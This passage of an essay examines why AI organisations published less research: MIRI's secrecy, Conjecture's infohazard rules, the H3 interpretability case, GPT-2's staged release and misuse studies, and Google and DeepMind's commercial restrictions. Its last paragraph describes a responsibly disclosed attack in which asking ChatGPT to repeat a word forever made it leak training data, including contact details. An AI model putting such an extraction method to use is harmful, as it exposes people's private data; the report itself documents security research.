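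Ben Pace called closed-by-default "a very bad strategy" for outreach and building the field, but thought it sensible for an organisation that cared only about making research progress. David Manheim recognised the problem of mental walls from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing some defences in public in case they give attackers ideas. So critics and defenders mostly agreed on the policy's drawbacks but disagreed on whether MIRI's private progress would outweigh them, which outsiders had no way to judge.

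### How the private research turned out

In the 2018 announcement, Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to fail soon. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he reported that the part that had excited him most had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. They had also been working too slowly for the time they thought was left. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the programme and others turned to new experiments.

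Soares had predicted that secrecy would speed up MIRI's research considerably. The result doesn't support his prediction, but it doesn't refute it, because nobody knows how an open version of the same programme would have done. Outside critics might have found a fatal flaw in the first year or had nothing useful to say. Later, in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal view said that "the research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

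MIRI's accounts show little sign of the feared loss of funding. It raised about $5.1 million in 2018 and more than $6 million in 2020, when it felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, gave $1.4 million of the 2018 total and $4.38 million in 2020, while the money from everyone else fell from about $3.7 million to about $2 million. Smaller donors may have given less because they couldn't see the work. But the winter fundraiser had brought in almost $1 million in 2018, so its absence and swings in cryptocurrency gifts could also explain much of the fall.

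MIRI kept publishing some theory throughout. In 2020 it named two new frameworks, Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" and Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism", as its most interesting public work, but warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. It does not appear to have released the results of the private programme. If they were as disappointing as Soares thought, there may have been little to release, although a record of what failed and why could have saved other researchers some effort.

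In 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It had come to believe that safety research would not succeed in time, and the public reaction to ChatGPT had made government action look less hopeless. It now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI still worried about speeding up AI development after its research failed, but it now responded by arguing publicly for a halt instead of keeping its work private.

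### What a nonprofit's secrecy is evidence for

MIRI had no product or customers to protect, and it gave up a benefit by keeping its research private, since publishing helps a nonprofit attract donors and staff. Its policy is therefore good evidence that concern about accelerating AI can lead an organisation to stop publishing without any commercial motive, and that people who gave this reason in 2018 could be sincere. The evidence is somewhat weaker because MIRI also wanted to save time and avoid distraction.

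MIRI's decision does little to explain why OpenAI or Google, which had competitors, later published less. It also did not noticeably reduce the amount of AI research being published. MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020, and by its own account, most outsiders would have considered its research to be of only academic interest.

MIRI's example also only partly fits the Charter. OpenAI had expected sharing safety research to become more important, but MIRI withheld its safety research because it believed nobody could reliably separate it from capabilities research.

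Other safety organisations adopted similar rules. The most detailed is the *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, a company that worked on AI alignment and experimented with large models. Conjecture used "infohazard" to mean information that would bring AGI sooner. It labelled every project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, and any new project that could conceivably improve AI capabilities had to start as secret. Even Conjecture's interest in a published technique for training networks faster counted as an infohazard, because revealing it would draw attention to the technique.

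Conjecture specified the procedure that MIRI had left vague. One named person had access to every secret and private project and settled disputes. A private project could become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, including the company's leaders, would lose their job. Conjecture justified its access lists by calculating that if each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. At 99% each, the chance is about 74%.

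Conjecture is weaker evidence about motives than MIRI, because it may also have had a commercial motive. It was not an independent case either, since Yudkowsky and Kosoy, among others, commented on its policy before it was published. Anthropic, a much larger company, also restricted what it published about capabilities.

### The Hungry Hungry Hippos case

MIRI never published its own results, so they can't be used to check whether its fear of speeding up AI was justified. A better test is a case from 2022, in which someone designed a more capable system using a published result from other researchers' safety work.

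In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study of how language models use the text they are given. It is a work of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. An induction head is a small part of a transformer that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared on page one, an induction head helps the model continue "Mrs" with "Dalloway" on page two. The researchers said that studying this matters for safety because a model that learns from its context is harder to predict after it has read a long text.

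In December 2022, Fu, Dao and colleagues used the finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to improve state space models, a rival to the transformer. A transformer compares every word with every other word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. State space models instead carry a running summary forward, and their work grows almost in proportion to the length. But they were worse than transformers at language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

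Fu and colleagues turned the behaviour of induction heads into a test. A model reads a string of symbols that includes a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model must recall the symbol that followed it the first time. A second test, associative recall, requires the model to remember several pairs. Small transformers solved both tests, but existing state space models did not. The researchers concluded that these state space models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular event and to compare symbols far apart in the text.

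Their new layer, H3, supplies both. One component keeps a short record of recent symbols, and a second can store a symbol for the rest of the text. Multiplying their outputs by signals from the input lets the model check for a match. The researchers then trained larger models on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

| Design | Induction head test (% correct) | Associative recall test (% correct) | Perplexity on web text |
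|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another earlier one | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap. A hybrid that kept two of the transformer's attention layers did better still, at 19.6, and larger hybrids generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size. So a published interpretability finding did help other people design a more capable system, and it took months rather than the five or ten years Soares had imagined.

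It is less clear how much the finding contributed. The associative recall test came from a 2016 paper on a different subject, and the new layer also borrowed from earlier work on more efficient forms of attention. Much of the gain in training speed came from a better way of running the calculations on graphics chips. When Fu and colleagues added two attention layers to Gated State Spaces, the older design that had failed both tests, it reached 19.8, almost level with the H3 hybrid. The insight from induction heads therefore did very little to improve the hybrids, the best models in the paper, on this measure.

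The largest H3 model had 2.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the 175 billion of GPT-3 two years earlier. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post about H3, one researcher argued that no advance of this kind had yet lasted once developers built bigger models, and that the case should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. So few new designs survive that a single one is little evidence of the danger, though one that did survive could matter a great deal. The researcher was writing too soon after H3 to rule out that a later design would build on it. Another participant thought that interpretability had done as little for safety as for capabilities, and that more people were trying to use it for capabilities.

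Safety researchers saw the better state space models as a possible leak, but a Stanford essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, counts them among the improvements that prove the worth of interpretability research.

Soares returned to the subject in 2023, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supported interpretability research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected it to reach such insights before it made AI safe. Once it reached them, he thought, researchers should stop publishing and share their work only within a network of people committed to not using it to advance capabilities. One reader replied that interpretability tools, like other software, get better because thousands of people use and complain about them. The reader would accept capabilities arriving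 six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

Soares conceded that closing the field too early would stunt its growth. He also thought keeping direct capabilities research private was much more important, and told anyone campaigning for secrecy to start there.

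## GPT-2 in 2019, the first large test of withholding for safety

On 14 February 2019, ten months after publishing its Charter, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs of English, but withheld the full version. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce abuse and spam. It quoted the Charter's forecast that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, and wrote that the decision might represent "the early beginnings of such concerns", which it expected to grow.

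According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety before GPT-2. MIRI had done so three months earlier, but it was small and worried mainly that publishing would speed up AI development, rather than that its work would be misused.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model was a scaled-up version of its predecessor, GPT, with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), and had more than ten times GPT's parameters and training data. OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a version about a twelfth of the full size. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training data and the training code. Other researchers could read about GPT-2's design and test scores, but they couldn't run the full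 model.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment. It knew some researchers could rebuild the model but hoped only a few organisations would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss such systems. A year earlier, Brundage and colleagues had asked anyone who limited publication to explain the limits publicly, and OpenAI did so.

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss the matter again within six months. In May it adopted staged release, which means publishing progressively larger versions of a model while watching for harm.

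| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions, and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | A template agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

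Four research institutions also got early access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detection, and the University of Oregon worked on bias. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported the early findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

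### Credibility, detection and misuse

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her collaborator Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article, and a person picked the best of its continuations. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles.

Hand-picked stories show what a patient propagandist could produce with the model, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study to test its output without human selection. They used 300 stories from each of the three larger versions, all continuing the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements. Two hundred people per version each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter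 version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible, and none wrote that they suspected a machine had written it. But one complained that a story made no sense because it described two long nuclear wars between the US and North Korea.

OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. That is reasonable on its own, but a lab that compares each version only with the previous one can justify a large change in small steps. Credibility rose more between the 355-million and 774-million versions. Kreps and McCain reported that result in October, two months after OpenAI released the 774-million version, although their hand-picked samples had suggested the same thing.

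OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate at telling the full model's writing from human writing, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. To see why, suppose a machine wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of post will catch 95 of the 100 but also wrongly flag 495 human posts, so about five in six of the posts it flags will be human.

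An attacker can also make detection harder by training the model further. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell from about 84% to 76%. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, and it quickly learned the vocabulary and arguments of each. They then ran its output through Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to both write and detect fake news. Grover missed most of the extremist texts. But it almost never labeled human writing as machine-written, so even a few flagged texts from one account would be grounds for suspicion.

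OpenAI also watched online forums with a history of organising hate and disinformation campaigns. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no working tools or large-scale misuse. Most of these people understood little about the technology. Solaiman and colleagues believed press coverage of the announcement had started the talk, which had declined by mid-May. They could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing in private. For most of this time the public had only the smaller versions, so the lack of visible misuse can't show whether OpenAI had worried too much or its precaution had worked.

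### Two students rebuild the model

In August 2019, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University released their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted Grover's published code, collected web pages through links on Reddit as OpenAI had done, and used about $50,000 worth of computing provided by Google. On most of the datasets they tried, their model predicted text about as well as the original GPT-2.

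By August OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Unlike these groups, the students gave the full-size weights to everyone. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained a model of the same size and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum*, he accepted that his model would have had less impact than OpenAI's, but thought that releasing it would undermine his message.

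OpenAI's decision delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy could not work for long once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a small version. To keep an ability to itself for years, a lab would also have to withhold its methods, a much larger retreat from open publishing than OpenAI made in 2019. Its success would also depend on what other labs published. Grover's developers withheld their largest model for a while, but their published code saved the Brown students a good deal of work.

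The lesson applies best to models that are cheap to train. Many universities and criminal gangs could afford $50,000. If a model costs many millions to train, far fewer people can rebuild it from a paper, so withholding the weights should delay replication for longer.

The students defended their release partly by arguing that a language model is the best tool for detecting text that such models generate. OpenAI's results count against this, because its best detector was built on RoBERTa, a model not designed to generate text, and worked better than one built on a GPT-2 of equivalent size. The detector needed examples of GPT-2's output for training, but a lab can publish those without releasing the model, as OpenAI had done in May.

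### The critics and the replies

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the first reaction of language researchers in academia as largely negative. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back for publicity. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl remarked that withholding the model made it look more important while preventing anyone from replicating it.

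EFF, a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for letting a few journalists use the full GPT-2 model before the research came out, while outside experts had no access. Headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. The Next Web mocked the headlines but regarded briefing reporters in advance as normal practice.

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning academic whose blog post Zeus News reproduces, thought OpenAI's fears might well be genuine. But he saw GPT-2 as ordinary progress that any of dozens of labs might match in a month or two, so he couldn't see what withholding it would achieve. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had expected others to catch up and only wanted time for a discussion. Lipton answered that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start one. He was right that others could easily build the model, though it took longer than he expected for anyone to release a full-size version.

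It is hard to test whether OpenAI wanted publicity, because a sincere warning would have made news too. A commercial motive looks less likely, because OpenAI announced a for-profit arm in March 2019 and could have tried to sell access to GPT-2, but it gave the weights away in November.

Hugh Zhang of Stanford was more concerned about open science. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, Zhang argued that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build on one another's code, and that they needed the code to check extraordinary claims. Zhang also argued that if such an influential lab stopped sharing, others might follow.

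Zhang also thought there was little danger, because fake text and pictures work by deception and lose most of their power once people know they exist. Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs and be believed because few people knew this was possible. Now that everyone knows about Photoshop, the same trick achieves much less. A bomb, by contrast, kills people whether or not they know about bombs, so society has to restrict access to it. Zhang would still have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

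A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Rebecca Crootof, writing in Lawfare, credited OpenAI for explaining its worries and sharing the model with partners, since complete secrecy favours large institutions over small ones. But Crootof wanted researchers to consider harms beyond deliberate misuse and bias.

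### When publishing helps attackers

Both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually warns its maker before telling the public, a practice called "responsible disclosure". OpenAI used that phrase for its decision about GPT-2. Critics borrowed the idea that secrecy protects poorly because attackers will find the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that lessons from software may not apply to AI.

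They asked whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the same thing themselves, or if they lack the skill to use it. The people who gain most can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Who gains most also depends on what a lab publishes. A new idea in a paper helps strong teams that had nearly reached it, code helps weaker teams, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model. OpenAI published the paper and withheld the weights, so it mainly hindered attackers with less skill and money, as Solaiman and colleagues recognised.

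Defenders gain from publication only if somebody can find a fix and get people to use it. This is often easy for a software flaw, because a programmer can write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update can deliver it. Attackers may well have found the flaw anyway. Publishing it therefore tends to improve security, at least once the maker has had time to prepare.

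In biology, by contrast, a paper that explains how to make a new virus may help an attacker straight away, while defenders may have no remedy. Scientists still had no vaccine for HIV, for example. Even a known remedy can be hard to spread. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and found no simple, complete fix short of giving up the master-key system. People would have to change the locks by hand, building by building.

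Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws because it often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They succeeded because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that a software patch cannot change. People can learn to be more suspicious, as Zhang hoped, but they may then also disbelieve true reports. Detectors help only partly, because an attacker can discard the texts they flag and use the rest.

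They also rejected the argument that a lab may as well publish because somebody else soon will. If every lab reasons like that, everything gets published, so they thought researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This is a fair ethical reply to the Brown students, but it doesn't help a lab that is the only one withholding its research.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with a potential for misuse would reduce security in a significant share of cases, but they did not estimate the share. They also left out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as faster science and the chance to see what labs are working on, so a paper could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

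### What researchers thought they had to share

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about publication norms in September and October 2019, when OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Academics were more likely to reply than people in industry, but the two groups' answers about sharing did not differ significantly.

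Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it, although only 20% agreed strongly. The question described a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, so a respondent could agree and still oppose withholding any work.

Asked what researchers must share, 84% of respondents said a general description of the methods must be shared every time, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Support for sharing results and detailed methods was also very high, while respondents generally thought that researchers should be encouraged, not required, to share code and training data. Despite the outcry, OpenAI had published the parts its colleagues considered essential, and they considered most of what it withheld optional. Leaving the methods out of a paper would break a much stronger norm.

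### Whether a norm of withholding followed

OpenAI told the press that it wanted to establish a norm of keeping some dangerous advances in the laboratory. In 2019 it began working on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations. Their project looked at staged release and at review inside each lab. Salesforce tried a process based on the project before publishing the language model CTRL that September.

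A few developers were cautious for a while. Grover's creators first gave their largest model only to researchers who asked, then released it to everybody several months later. The start-up AI21 Labs limited its public text generator to a model about as large as the versions of GPT-2 and Grover already available. The language software company Hugging Face kept some models private. But Salesforce released CTRL in full at once. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, argued that the dangers were a reason for more openness, because researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse.

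Conferences took up a milder version of the idea. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to describe the wider impact of their work, including possible harm, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds. It did not generally expect authors to leave out methods or results.

The GPT-2 case did not lead to a field-wide norm of withholding research for safety, and later developers responded to similar worries in different ways. According to *Decoding Large-Language Models* (2024), Meta's OPT team cited harmful uses and bias as reasons to give researchers the models before a wider release, while Sanh and colleagues released their data, models and tools, citing transparency.

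OpenAI did not use staged release for its next major language model, GPT-3, and kept the weights private. In October 2022 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board in an email that he wanted to openly release a model about as capable as GPT-3 before the start-up Stability did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. Willison (2026) quotes the email from the court case between Musk and Altman.

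Willison (2025) reported in February that Altman thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. OpenAI was soon preparing its first language model with public weights since GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases*, Nathan Lambert thought the most telling explanation came from OpenAI's chief operating officer, who said that developers, businesses and governments had asked for such a model.

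## The case that commercial competition closed the research

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights in 2019, it still published the method, which most researchers considered the essential part. In 2023 Google, whose researchers had invented much of the technology behind language models, began withholding methods as well. A commercial explanation for this doesn't require anyone to have feared AI. Companies published while it helped them hire and did their business little harm, and they stopped once competitors could turn the same papers into products.

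### Why companies gave research away

In the 2017 journal version of his paper on openness, Bostrom gave several reasons why companies published research they had paid for, even though competitors could then use the ideas without paying for the research.

Recruitment was probably the most important selfish reason for AI labs to be open. Researchers build a reputation by publishing, which helps them get their next job, so they prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom thought this mattered most to the most capable young researchers, who had the most to gain from showing what they could do.

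Another reason companies published was to keep up with everyone else's work. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, used that term for a company's ability to recognise valuable outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially, and argued that it depends largely on what the company's people already know. Engineers who have never trained a neural network, for example, will get little from a paper on how to train a better one. Strictly, this is a reason to do research rather than to publish it. But the people who could follow the field best also wanted to take part in it, and it is hard to stay welcome at conferences for long without sharing your own work.

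A company can also profit from an idea that everyone is free to copy. Copying takes time, so the inventor gets a head start, and the inventor may own something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example was a mining company that finds a better way to extract ore and profits from its own deposits even if other companies use the same technique. Google was in a similar position in 2004, when its engineers Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat published MapReduce, a method for splitting a huge calculation among thousands of computers. Others copied the method, but Google still had its search engine, computers and advertisers.

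### What changes when a result can be sold

Suppose a new technique cuts the cost of running a language model by a tenth. A lab that spends $10 million a year on running models saves $1 million, and a paper about the technique may well be worth more than that in reputation and recruits. If the lab later spends $10 billion a year, the saving is $1 billion, and a rival that reads the paper can save a similar amount and cut its prices. The paper still attracts about as many recruits as before. The lab has good reason to keep the technique secret, even though it is no more dangerous than before.

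*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with tighter publication rules at DeepMind, which Zeki's researchers thought might have made the lab less attractive.

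But in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7, although neither publishes much about how it builds its models. DeepMind staff told Nolan about large cash offers, shares in companies about to go public and frustration at falling behind. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* adds that researchers couldn't get enough of Google's own chips. The publication rules were probably a minor cause of the departures. If so, a lab can now stop publishing without losing the competition for staff, which supports the commercial explanation.

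Keeping up with outside work also becomes a weaker reason to publish. A lab with hundreds of experienced researchers can understand other people's papers whether or not it writes its own, and it has less to learn from its main rivals once they stop publishing too. Researchers still take ideas with them when they change jobs, as Bostrom noted. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Secrecy therefore gives a company a lead of only months or perhaps a few years, but that can be worth a lot in a close race.

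Google's position also changed because language models, which had improved its search engine, might now replace it. Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared that ChatGPT would damage its search business (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). In Bostrom's mining analogy, Google had published a technique that might make its own ore worthless.

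### The Transformer paper and the weakness of patents

In 2017 eight Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer. Most earlier language models processed a sentence one word at a time. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so developers could train much larger models. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model in 2018, and the T in ChatGPT stands for "transformer". In a February 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Shazeer and Dean that other companies owed tens if not hundreds of billions of dollars of their market value to the paper.

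Google received a US patent on the transformer in 2019, but its rivals kept building on the design, and Google does not appear to have sued any of them over it.

Patents protect AI methods poorly. An applicant has to publish how the invention works, so competitors learn the idea long before any court case. American courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas, so the patent has to cover a more specific arrangement, which a competitor may be able to change while keeping the benefit. Infringement is also hard to detect, because a competitor trains its model on its own computers and shows customers only the answers, which seldom reveal how the model was trained. And a large company that sues another can expect to be sued back, since each probably uses something the other has patented.

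Patents protect drug companies much better than AI labs. A drug company's product is a particular molecule, and a competitor can't sell the same molecule without regulators and chemists finding out, so the company can publish its research and still make money from it. If patents worked as well for AI, Google could have kept its researchers happy by letting them publish and charged competitors for using the ideas. Since they don't, a lab that wants exclusive use of a method usually has to keep it secret.

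Publishing the paper may not be why Google lost its lead. Dean told Patel that Google staff could use an internal chatbot, Meena, before ChatGPT came out. The company hesitated to release such systems because they got facts wrong and could say offensive things, and Dean admitted that it "didn't quite appreciate" how useful they could be for tasks outside search. Google had the idea and a working chatbot, but lost time by holding back its release. Shazeer thought Google had probably needed to see from other companies' work how large the opportunity was, and he was glad the transformer had spread.

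Others at Google seem to have learned a harsher lesson. In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Márquez reports that researchers told the Financial Times that products now come before research. One could not imagine the company publishing a paper like the transformer paper today. Managers could have acted on that lesson whether or not it was right.

### Google's rules before and after ChatGPT

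Google reviewed its researchers' papers well before ChatGPT. In December 2020 Reuters reported that the company had added a check for papers on sensitive topics and had told some authors to "strike a positive tone". The same month Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, left in a dispute with managers who wanted her to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models. These interventions mostly concerned Google's reputation, and the company kept publishing technical papers on how to build models.

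In February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company. The Washington Post revealed this in May, and Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* quotes the opening of the story. Dean had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. He told staff that OpenAI had kept up by reading Google's papers. Under the new policy, researchers could publish only after Google had had a chance to use their findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

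Fox Business also reported that Google was speeding up its product launches at the same time. Before ChatGPT, Google had published its methods but held back its chatbot, partly for safety reasons. A company that had become more worried about misuse would be unlikely to have released its models to more people faster. Publishing less while launching faster makes much more sense for a company that wanted to catch up with a competitor and stop helping it. But a company worried about foreign governments might do the same, since using a chatbot reveals much less than a paper does about how to build one.

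Two years later, Dean and Shazeer discussed the policy on the record with Patel. Shazeer said that "these days we do publish a little less". Dean described the policy as a trade-off. He said Google might not publish work it considered "super critical". It might put an interesting technique into a product first and then decide whether to publish it, perhaps without some details. It published other work openly, and Dean said it still presented many papers at NeurIPS.

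Dean's example of the middle course was Night Sight, which lets Google's Pixel phones take good photographs in the dark. Google sold the feature first and published a research paper about it afterwards. The example shows that Google had a habit of delaying papers for the sake of products even when, as with a camera feature, safety was not an issue. Neither man mentioned danger as a reason for publishing less, although Dean raised safety when he explained why Google had been slow to release a chatbot.

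### From PaLM to PaLM 2

Google published a long paper on its language model PaLM in April 2022 and a technical report on its successor, PaLM 2, in May 2023. Comparing the two shows what the company had begun to leave out.

| Detail | PaLM, April 2022 | PaLM 2, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest model | 540 billion parameters | Withheld, except that it was significantly smaller than PaLM |
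| Design | A transformer, with the number of layers and other dimensions | A transformer, with further details withheld |
| Training text | 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with the share from each of six kinds of source | Kinds of source named, without the total or their shares |
| Computers | 6,144 of Google's specialised chips | The type of chip, without the number |
| Test results | Published at length | Published at length |

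The PaLM paper even included advice on what to do when training goes wrong. The largest model's error suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions during training. Each time, the researchers went back to a copy saved about 100 steps before the jump, skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text, and carried on. A competitor might otherwise have to spend a lot of money to discover this fix.

Google's PaLM 2 report still shared some science. It described experiments on smaller models, which suggested that developers with more computing power should increase the size of the model and the amount of training text at about the same rate. But an outsider could no longer use the report to build something close to PaLM 2.

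Google published the size and training details of PaLM, which was mainly a research project at the time. A year later, it withheld those details for PaLM 2, a more capable model that it was selling and that was already in more than 25 Google products and features on the day it was announced. Google may partly have been following its competitor OpenAI, which had left the same details out of its GPT-4 report two months earlier.

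### DeepMind's six-month embargo

Google merged Dean's research group, Google Brain, with DeepMind in April 2023 and put Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven unnamed current and former DeepMind research scientists, reported that the lab had made publishing much harder.

According to Nolan's summary, the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Two people told the Financial Times that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said that the lab was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit or results that made its Gemini models look bad. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports the complaint that being unable to publish is a "career killer" for a researcher.

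DeepMind answered that it had always been committed to advancing research and was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the lab told the Financial Times that it still published hundreds of papers a year. The same person said the new rules were meant to help researchers, who had become frustrated at spending time on work that the lab would later reject for strategic or competitive reasons. In defending the rules this way, the person acknowledged that the lab was rejecting papers for competitive reasons.

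The embargo's length is weak evidence of a motive. Six months would give Google's engineers time to build a finding into Gemini before anybody else saw it, but OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse. Which papers Google delayed matters more. It reportedly delayed those it considered "strategic", which could include a cheaper way to train a harmless model and might exclude a paper on a dangerous but unprofitable topic.

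Google has shown no sign of relaxing the rules since, and the commercial pressure on the lab has grown. In August 2026 Hassabis became chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting directly to Google's chief executive. DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the parent company was absorbing the lab. Google disputed that power was moving to its California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

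### The papers that embarrassed Gemini and ChatGPT

Some of the research that DeepMind reportedly held back contained no valuable secrets. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* summarises complaints that the lab had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's own models and in OpenAI's. In the original report, a current employee described one paper that found Gemini less capable or less safe than rivals, particularly GPT-4, and another that revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT.

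If the account of the first paper is right, it is the best evidence here for a commercial motive. Criminals, foreign laboratories and competitors would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from a comparison that Gemini loses, unlike from a training method. Publishing it would mainly lead customers to buy something else. A paper exposing Gemini's safety failures might help people abuse it, but that would be a reason to fix the failures before publishing or to leave out the details of the attacks.

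The ChatGPT paper is harder to interpret. An attacker could have used it, so there was a safety reason to be careful. The employee instead said the lab feared publication would look like retaliation against OpenAI. Competition doesn't quite explain this fear either, since a company that only wanted to beat OpenAI should have been glad to publish its rival's flaws. It looks more like two large companies avoiding a public quarrel that would hurt both.

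A person close to DeepMind denied that the lab blocked papers about security vulnerabilities and said it routinely published them under a responsible disclosure policy, after warning the company concerned.

DeepMind had followed such a policy before. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, several of them at DeepMind, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever eventually made it produce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and published in November, after a 90-day wait.

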